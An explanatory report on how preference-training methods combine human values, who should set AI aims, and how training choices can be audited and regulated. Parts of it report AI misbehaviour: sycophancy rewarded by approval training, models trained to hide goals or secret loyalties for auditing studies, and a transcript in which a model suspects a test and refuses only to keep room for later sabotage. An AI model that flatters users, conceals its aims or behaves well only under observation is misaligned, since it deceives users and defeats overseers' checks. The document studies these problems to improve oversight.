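The first model is trained to write responses that people prefer to the second model's, and the second is trained to lower the first's win rate. If the first always answers A, it wins 60% of comparisons against B or C and half of those against A, so no opponent can beat it. If it always answers B, an opponent that answers A wins 60% of the time. Nash learning therefore picks A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that whenever one response wins every pairwise vote (the Condorcet winner), Nash learning picks it.

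Sometimes no response beats every other by majority vote. If three equal groups rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. In this case Nash learning gives a mixture of responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that Nash learning matches a voting rule called the maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulated a choice among three colours. A method based on this rule returned each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF returned the same arbitrary colour every time.

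A third rule comes from *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which fits a separate reward model to each group of like-minded raters, then trains the assistant to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. Suppose each person in the first example gets 2 points from their favourite response, 1 from the next and 0 from the last. Answering B two-thirds of the time and A one-third gives both groups 1.33 points on average, and no other mixture gives the worse-off group more. The result would be the same if the groups were 99% and 1% of the population. Some people will see this as a merit of the rule and others as a flaw. The rule also assumes that a point means the same to both groups.

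None of these answers is a mistake. A is the majority's favourite but the last choice of 40% of people, while B is nobody's last choice. Someone has to decide whether the majority's favourite should win over a compromise. An engineer who replaces RLHF with Nash learning to improve a benchmark score makes that decision, perhaps without noticing.

Whoever picks the responses that raters compare has influence too. If C is removed, B loses its wins over it and A comes first, so adding a response that nobody ranks first changes the winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counting also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, A wins if just over a fifth of all raters, all from the majority, falsely rank B last.

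These results describe ideal training. In practice, datasets rarely compare every pair of responses equally often, and a network's scores for different responses are not independent. A trained model may therefore follow none of these rules exactly, but it will still combine the preferences in some way.

### Developers, raters and users

Developers currently make most of these decisions. OpenAI publishes its aims in the Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the Spec, sets boundaries and trains models to respect them. Businesses direct the applications they build on the models within those boundaries, and users direct the work. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that staff from many departments approve the final text.

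The best argument for leaving the choice to developers is that they know the most. They see how models fail in use and can test a rule before adopting it. They also answer for the results in court and in the press, but a company that bears the liability will want behaviour that protects the company. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists guarding OpenAI against legal and reputational harm among its three goals. In the same document, OpenAI promises not to optimise responses for revenue, or for time on its site that doesn't benefit users. Outsiders can't easily check this promise, because OpenAI leaves its training recipe out of the Spec, which it calls "an interface, not an implementation".

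Developers' knowledge doesn't give them full control over how their models behave. When OpenAI tested its models against its Model Spec, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

Raters and users know whether an answer helped them, so a developer that trains on their ratings doesn't have to guess. Any developer that uses preference data gives them some authority over how the model behaves. But training on approval rewards flattery, as the GPT-4o update showed, and the people who give feedback may not resemble the people it affects.

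Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the second problem with an invented chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on everyone's ratings makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

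The reward model has no data on who gave each rating, so it can't separate a minority's strong need from random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues address this by estimating a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that raters disagree. They tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and it detected the conflict between the two standards. When they marked down responses with disputed scores, the reward model was much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Someone still has to decide what to do about the disagreements the method finds.

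### Asking the public

The case for involving the public rests on legitimacy. Chatbots affect people who never rate a response or use the product, and no company has a mandate to set standards for them. Three projects have tried to collect wider views. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports the company's survey on its Model Spec. Academic researchers led by Hannah Rose Kirk created PRISM, a survey with a dataset of conversations, in 2024.

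| Project | Participants | What they did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | About 1,000 US adults | Proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's | Anthropic trained a test model on the rules |
| OpenAI's survey | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts | OpenAI revised parts of the Model Spec |
| PRISM | 1,500 people from 75 countries | Described their values, then rated answers from 21 models in live conversations | No model, but other researchers use the data |

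Anthropic's experiment came closest to measuring what public input does to a model. The participants used Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote, and the organisers kept rules that had support across the groups. This way of combining preferences favours consensus over a bare majority. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The team used Constitutional AI to train one model on the public's principles and another on the company's. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the two did about equally well in mathematics, language and helpfulness.

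Because both models went through the same kind of training, the difference probably comes from the principles. The experiment compared only one public list with one company list, so it doesn't show that public input generally reduces bias. It did have a small effect on a released product, as Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights from the public's list to the constitution for Claude 3.

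OpenAI's participants ranked responses and did not vote on the Spec itself. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec, then compared the two sets of rankings. They agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure depends on how the reasoning model interprets the Spec, and OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the model had already learned about people rather than the content of the Spec.

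Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified its wording on political content, rejected a proposal on tailored political messages and postponed one on erotica. OpenAI had reasons for caution, since a participant who judges one political message can't see the effect of a million such messages aimed at different voters. But OpenAI only consulted the participants. It chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and made the final decisions. It never asked participants whether they agreed with the final proposals, and it said that changes to the Spec's highest-level rules were the least likely to succeed.

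PRISM found that the ranking of its 21 models depended on who rated them. A developer who recruits a thousand raters in one country has therefore made a choice about values before training begins, even if the fairest possible voting rule is used to combine their ratings.

### Customisation within limits

Disagreement matters less if people don't have to share one answer. If each person in the A, B, C example can choose, 60% get A, 40% get B and everyone gets their favourite. OpenAI relies heavily on this idea. In its 2025 Spec, every instruction has one of five levels of authority:

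| Level | Who sets it | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI | Only OpenAI |
| Developer | Businesses that build on the model (OpenAI sets defaults) | OpenAI, and the businesses for defaults |
| User | Users (OpenAI sets defaults) | OpenAI and the businesses, and users for defaults |
| Guideline | OpenAI | Businesses and users, even by implication |

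A user who asks for a realistic pirate, for example, implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. Truthfulness is a user-level default, so users must ask explicitly to set it aside. OpenAI gives businesses wide latitude because it expects businesses with overly restrictive rules to lose customers.

Customisation can work, since a prompt alone made a post-trained model express a chosen value far more often in experiments by Arora and colleagues. But most people presumably never change the defaults, so whoever sets them still decides for most users. A user also can't consent on behalf of other people, which is why no developer should let users switch off a refusal to help with weapons. And some people would choose to be flattered, including those whom flattery harms most.

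### What regulators could require

Governments could require certain outcomes or prescribe methods, and China does some of both. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". They also require developers to write clear rules for labelling data and to train the labellers. In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 directed federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral.

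Elected governments have a mandate that companies lack, and they can bind every developer at once, so that none loses customers by being the first to stop its models from flattering users. The main danger is that a government will use this power to impose its own politics. China's requirement that generative AI uphold "core socialist values" is an obvious example, but a rule requiring neutrality carries the same risk, because someone has to decide what counts as neutral.

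The evidence gives little support to rules that ban or require particular training algorithms. The DPO stage made OLMo-2 more likely to abandon correct answers and Tülu 3 less likely, so either banning or requiring DPO could make some models less honest. Rules could instead require an outcome whatever the training method, such as a maximum rate at which a model abandons correct answers when a user objects, but developers can train models to pass the test. A legal duty to document training is a lighter option that leaves the choice of method to the developer.

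### Where companies stood in late 2026

OpenAI organises its latest statement of its aims, the Model Spec of October 2026, around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that users and businesses can change. OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance.

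Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found the chain of command essentially unchanged, with one exception. Users can now override the rule on controlling the unintended consequences of the model's actions, which used to be root-level. Mowshowitz also objects that the five values often conflict, and that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show how to settle hard cases.

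The new Spec rejects two ways of working out what people want: optimising for immediate approval, which was OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o, and having the model decide privately what someone "really" wants or what future society should choose. The model may point out something the user has overlooked, but it leaves the decision to them. It must also support human oversight and correction. In March 2026, OpenAI explained this approach by saying that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be judging morality for everyone.

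A public dispute over whether AI should ever decide began a month after the new Spec. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument is that once an AI demonstrably prevents more deaths than people do, it is hard to defend refusing to let it decide. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that society would want to hand "life-critical" decisions to AI. He has also said that people will often want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, rejected any "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

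Amodei called the idea that he favours surrendering free will "absurd". He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused rival leaders of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him.

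All four companies publicly favour human control, but that is compatible with almost any answer to the four decisions. "People" could mean a company's board, its paying users, a panel of a thousand or a parliament, and these would give different instructions. Human control at the top also doesn't prevent AI from making many of the smaller choices. Models already judge responses in Constitutional AI, and a model drafted some of the changes to OpenAI's Spec after the public survey. OpenAI acknowledged that such a heavily automated process may not have enough legitimacy.

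### Aims for the public, methods for developers

One compromise would have each group do what it does best. The public would set the aims, developers would pick the methods, and outsiders would check the results. OpenAI's distinction between an interface and its implementation suggests a similar division. The compromise works well for behaviour that people can specify and test. If the public wants a model to refuse to help with weapons, it has little reason to care whether PPO or DPO produced the refusals.

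It works less well when the method itself contains a value judgement. If the public asks for answers most people would prefer, that could mean either A or B in the earlier example, and the developer's choice of algorithm determines which.

The compromise fails when a method has effects that nobody thought to specify. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, the same preference pairs could change a model's opinions on immigration a great deal under DPO and hardly at all under PPO. The SFT datasets, usually meant to teach models to follow instructions, had also shaped their opinions. A public panel that asked for a helpful assistant would not have addressed these effects, and an outside reviewer who checked only for helpfulness would have missed them. Binz and colleagues found that post-training makes models worse than their base models at predicting human errors, and no panel would have thought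 to ask for that ability to be preserved.

Adding effects to the list of aims helps only with those someone has already found. OpenAI says it treats training that teaches behaviour inconsistent with the Spec as a serious bug, and it has published tests that cover as much of the Spec as possible. But an effect on a subject the Spec doesn't mention isn't inconsistent with it, and tests built from the Spec aren't designed to detect that effect.

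Under a better arrangement, a developer that changes its method would compare the old and new models on a wide range of behaviour, including behaviour nobody had asked about, and report any difference that involves values to whoever sets the aims. Engineers would still make most choices between PPO and DPO, because most comparisons would reveal no such difference. But the choice between Borda counting and majority voting would go to those who set the aims. The developer in the example would have to tell them that its training favours B although 60% of people prefer A, and ask whether B is an acceptable compromise.

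## How training choices can be reviewed and audited

A developer that compares an old and a new training method may miss a harmful side effect or have reasons not to report one. An outside reviewer can check the comparison, but only with the information the developer discloses.

### What a reviewer can learn from each kind of access

Each row of the table adds to the access in the row above.

| Access | A question the reviewer can answer | A question that stays open |
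|---|---|---|
| Released model | How often does the model abandon a correct answer when the user objects? | Did post-training cause this? |
| Checkpoint from each stage | At which stage did the behaviour change? | Was the algorithm or the data responsible? |
| Reward model and preference data | Does the reward favour agreement with users' mistakes? | Would another algorithm have made a more honest model from the same data? |
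| Training logs and rejected alternatives | Did the developer pass over a more honest version, and why? | How would versions that nobody trained have behaved? |

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outsiders had access only to the released model. They noticed its flattery within days but could not tell whether users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had caused it. With access to the reward model, they could have measured its bias towards agreement directly. With the preference data, reviewers can also predict some changes in a model's values before training, and those with enough computing power can train another model for comparison.

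Logs contain only what the developer measured at the time. If nobody tested the rejected versions for sycophancy, a reviewer can test them later only if the developer kept their weights. This requires little storage, since a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter.

### A worked review: replacing DPO with PPO

Suppose a developer wants to switch from DPO to PPO for an assistant with 8 billion parameters. Both methods start from the same SFT checkpoint and use the same preference pairs. PPO also needs a reward model, which the developer trains only on those pairs. The developer tries six settings for each method and picks one by a rule fixed in advance, such as the best chat score on unseen prompts. It then trains ten copies with each method, changing only the random seed, and records how far each copy has moved from the reference model.

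A fair comparison of training algorithms needs equal tuning, because the effects of unequal settings can be mistaken for a difference between the algorithms. It also needs several seeds, because Golechha and colleagues found that two runs that differ only in their seed can produce models that behave very differently.

Before training starts, the developer picks one main measure each for honesty, cooperation and safety, and sets the largest deterioration it would accept. It then calculates a 95% interval for each change:

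$$(\bar b-\bar a)\;\pm\;t\,s\,\sqrt{2/n}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the average rates of the unwanted behaviour under DPO and PPO, $n$ is the number of copies per method, and $s$ is the standard deviation between copies, assumed equal for both methods. The multiplier $t$ is about 2.1 for ten copies of each. PPO passes if the whole interval lies below the limit and fails if the whole interval lies above it. The results below are invented.

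| Unwanted behaviour | DPO | PPO | Change in points (95% interval) | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer after an objection | 12% | 13% | +1 (−0.9 to +2.9) | +3 | Pass |
| Keeps its tokens in a long public goods game | 50% | 54% | +4 (+1.2 to +6.8) | +5 | Undecided |
| Answers unfamiliar harmful requests | 2% | 6% | +4 (+2.6 to +5.4) | +2 | Fail |

With only five copies of each, the interval for the first row would run from −1.9 to +3.9, and the result would be undecided. The limits have to be set before anyone sees the results, because a team that already likes PPO could otherwise look at the last row and decide that six points would have been fine.

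After a failure, the developer could add safety examples and repeat the comparison, keep DPO, or accept the loss because PPO is better at something else. If it accepts the loss, the record should give the size of the loss, the reason, and the name of the person who had the authority to accept it.

The developer should also run many other tests, but treat their results as tentative. Among 20 independent measures with no real change, about one will fall outside its 95% interval by chance, so the developer should check any surprising result with a second set of random seeds.

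Calibration belongs on that longer list. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked at public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and OLMo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most benchmarks already supply what a tester needs, which is a confidence score $p_i$ and a mark $y_i$ of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score averages the squared gap between them over $N$ questions:

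$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has an expected calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.21, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers to doubt. Another model might report 95% confidence on half the questions and 45% on the rest, and be right at exactly those rates. It has the same accuracy and calibration error, but a lower Brier score of about 0.15.

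### What the comparison costs

The Olmo team's 21-day run of reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model cost about $226,000. Computing cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a similar run at 8 billion would cost about $56,500. Sixteen such PPO runs, six for tuning and ten with different random seeds, would cost about $900,000. The 16 DPO runs would add less than $10,000, even if each was as long as the Olmo team's whole search for a DPO learning rate. If testing takes 10–20% of the budget, the total is a little over $1 million.

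*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) quotes IBM's estimate that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $2 million for post-training and its experiments. The full review would cost about half that $2 million, which is a lot for a model of this size. Many preference-training runs are much shorter than the Olmo run, so a typical review should cost less.

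A trial with training runs a tenth as long would cost about $90,000, excluding testing. It could replace most of the tuning, provide an estimate of how much results vary between seeds, and reveal large differences early. The full-length model would still need testing, because side effects can grow with training, as inappropriate agreement did in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment. Using a different base model isn't a safe substitute either, since DPO and KTO swapped ranks on unfamiliar harmful requests when Janiak and colleagues changed the base model.

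A sensible compromise is to run the whole design as a short trial and then train two full-length copies with each method, for roughly $205,000 before testing costs. Two copies would show whether a problem from the trial had become much worse, though they can't give a narrow interval.

### Searching for behaviour nobody specified

The worked review covers only behaviour that someone thought to measure. Finding other behaviour requires searching the model. Researchers test search methods by planting a secret in a model and seeing who can find it.

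In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to conceal a goal and had teams of researchers try to uncover it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports how AI agents did on the same challenge. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time and tended to fixate on early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success, so a reviewer who can only chat with a model is at a disadvantage. The team had used this challenge while developing the agents, so the success rates may be lower on other models.

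A second agent wrote tests for behaviours that a researcher described. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. A third agent held hundreds of conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person then had to read many suspicious transcripts. Both agents suit reviews of a training change, because the third can suggest differences between the old and new models and the second can write tests to measure them.

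Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of targets for *AuditBench*, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 planted behaviours across the set, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. An AI investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if at least one was right.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
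|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes varied openings for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

More tools did not always help, partly because the investigator struggled to tell useful evidence from noise. But the averages don't show how much Petri's multi-turn conversations helped it identify sycophantic models, which defer to users. It succeeded in 41 of 64 runs with these conversations, compared with 17 using chat alone.

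The training method also affected how easy the models were to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues taught models to keep their secrets using either SFT on evasive answers or KTO, which also used the models' earlier confessions as negative examples. The KTO models confessed less often. Among models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations, the helper's prompts lost most of their advantage after KTO. A developer who penalises certain statements in preference training could therefore make a model harder to audit without meaning to. Only KTO used the confessions, so the difference may not be due to the algorithm alone.

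Companies can also test each other's models. Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of such tests in August 2025, and Anthropic found some sycophancy in models from both companies. Testing finished models can show how their behaviour differs, but not whether a training method caused the difference.

Other researchers look for changes inside the model. *GRAFT* (Geometric Representations of Alignment's Fingerprint in Transformer belief trajectories) measures, roughly, how preference training alters the way a model's internal representations turn from layer to layer. Across four pairs of models, each compared before and after preference training, value-related concepts showed 20 to 46 times as much of this turning as factual ones. The changes were concentrated at different depths in different models. *MENTIS* (2026) maps similar measures for 18 concepts across the 32 layers of an OLMo model.

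In *GRAFT*, DPO also appeared to change models along fewer internal dimensions than RLHF did. With only four pairs, differences in their data or base models could easily explain this result, and *GRAFT* treats it as a reason to run causal experiments. A large internal change isn't necessarily bad, either. For now, reviewers could use these measures to decide which subjects to test first, but shouldn't use them to pass or fail a model.

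### What the law requires in December 2026

The duties to document a training choice, to publish it and to have the model tested are separate. European law requires the most documentation of post-training, while the American state laws focus more on publication.

Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists what providers of general-purpose models must document, including their training methods and techniques, key design choices with their "rationale and assumptions", what the model is designed to optimise for, and how they obtained and selected the data. If a model poses systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities or reach could do serious harm across the EU, the provider must also describe its evaluations and their results and, where applicable, adversarial testing and adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning.

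Replacing DPO with PPO is arguably a key design choice under Annex XI, so the developer would have to record the reason for it. A reason such as "PPO scored higher in mathematics" would probably be enough. The annex does not require the developer to train another version of the model with DPO for comparison, or to test either version for sycophancy.

Providers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing its voluntary code of practice. The code's transparency chapter contains a standard documentation form, which in the copy published by Dastra includes a general description of the main stages of training. The completed form is not public. Companies that build on the model receive the parts meant for them, while regulators must request theirs and state a legal basis and purpose, according to IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form*.

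The duties began on 2 August 2025. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the EU's AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for older ones.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Alston & Bird. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report with each new model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows SB 53, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, but takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers can already register.

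The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Their transparency reports must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Developers who fail to publish, or who break their own framework, face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

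| Rules | Document | Publish | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Training methods, design choices and reasons, plus alignment work for systemic-risk models | Little about training methods | Systemic-risk models only |
| California's SB 53 | Framework for catastrophic risk | The framework and a report with each new model | No set test |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same, with unredacted copies kept for five years | The same | No set test |

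The code of practice sets out the most extensive testing commitments. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, signatories commit to benchmarks and red teaming for each systemic risk, and a separate appendix covers independent external evaluators.

Neither state law requires a developer to name its post-training method or explain the choice. New York's law defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident involving weapons of mass destruction, serious autonomous crime or a loss of control. A model that flatters hundreds of millions of people would fall outside that definition. But the New York office in charge may consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask about post-training without a new law.

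### What companies disclose about post-training

Since regulators' files are mostly closed, the public relies on what companies choose to disclose. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of transparency, using the flagship models of spring 2025. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Part of the fall may come from a harder test, because 55 of the indicators were new and the selection of companies had changed. On post-training, the results were:

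| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Training stages and their objectives | About half |
| Capabilities it optimised for in post-training | 7 |
| Post-training measures against risks | 8 |
| Which risk each measure addresses | 5 |
| How well the measures work | 3 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce those results | 0 |

Wan and colleagues found that fewer companies disclosed their training stages and objectives than in earlier years. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4. Meta's report on Llama 3 had briefly explained why it chose DPO over PPO. The index has no indicator for a company's reasons or the alternatives it rejected, so a company could get a perfect score without disclosing the information in the last row of the access table.

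### Objections to outside review

Developers can fairly say that a post-training recipe is a trade secret, but a reviewer can publish the behavioural results without revealing it. In the worked example, the public would learn that the new model answers 6% of unfamiliar harmful requests instead of 2%, but competitors would not learn the value of β or see any preference pairs. Similarly, the RAISE Act lets developers redact trade secrets but requires them to describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the secret.

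But too much confidentiality would defeat the purpose. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, which can't create public trust by itself. IBM earned every point for disclosing how it built its model, including its data and costs, so secrecy on this scale is at least partly a choice.

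A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Anthropic has published a transcript in which a model instructed to sabotage the company writes, "Is this real or a test?" It reasons that refusing a suspicious request could give it more freedom for sabotage later, so it refuses. A simple count of refusals would record this as good behaviour.

Comparing two training methods with the same tests does not solve this, because one method may produce a model that is better at detecting tests. Reviewers can reduce the risk by measuring behaviour in real conversations, as OpenAI did when it counted sycophantic replies from GPT-5 in live traffic. They can also examine earlier checkpoints and internal activations. None of these methods would reliably catch a capable model that was concealing its behaviour. Ordinary sycophancy is easier to detect, since a model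 that has only picked up a habit of agreeing should also agree during tests.

Auditors may also go easy on the companies that choose and pay them. Only five of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed which outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. A rival company is independent in one sense, but has its own interest in the result. A regulator could instead pick the auditors itself and charge developers for the audits, much as New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of running its new office. Setting limits before training also helps, because it leaves an auditor less room to excuse a bad result.

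Most small developers could not afford a $1 million comparison, and a rule that required one would favour the largest companies. Existing laws already set lighter requirements for some developers and models. The documentation required under Annex XI depends on a model's size and risk. The EU also exempts many open-source models, although Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that those with systemic risk are not exempt. In New York, frontier developers below the state's revenue limit have to report only basic facts, such as a model's intended uses and release date.

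A small company that fine-tunes someone else's model could skip the comparison of algorithms. It could run a short multiple-choice test for sycophancy and a set of unfamiliar harmful requests before and after its own training, and publish the results. Customers could then see whether the company had made the model worse, though not which part of the training caused a change.
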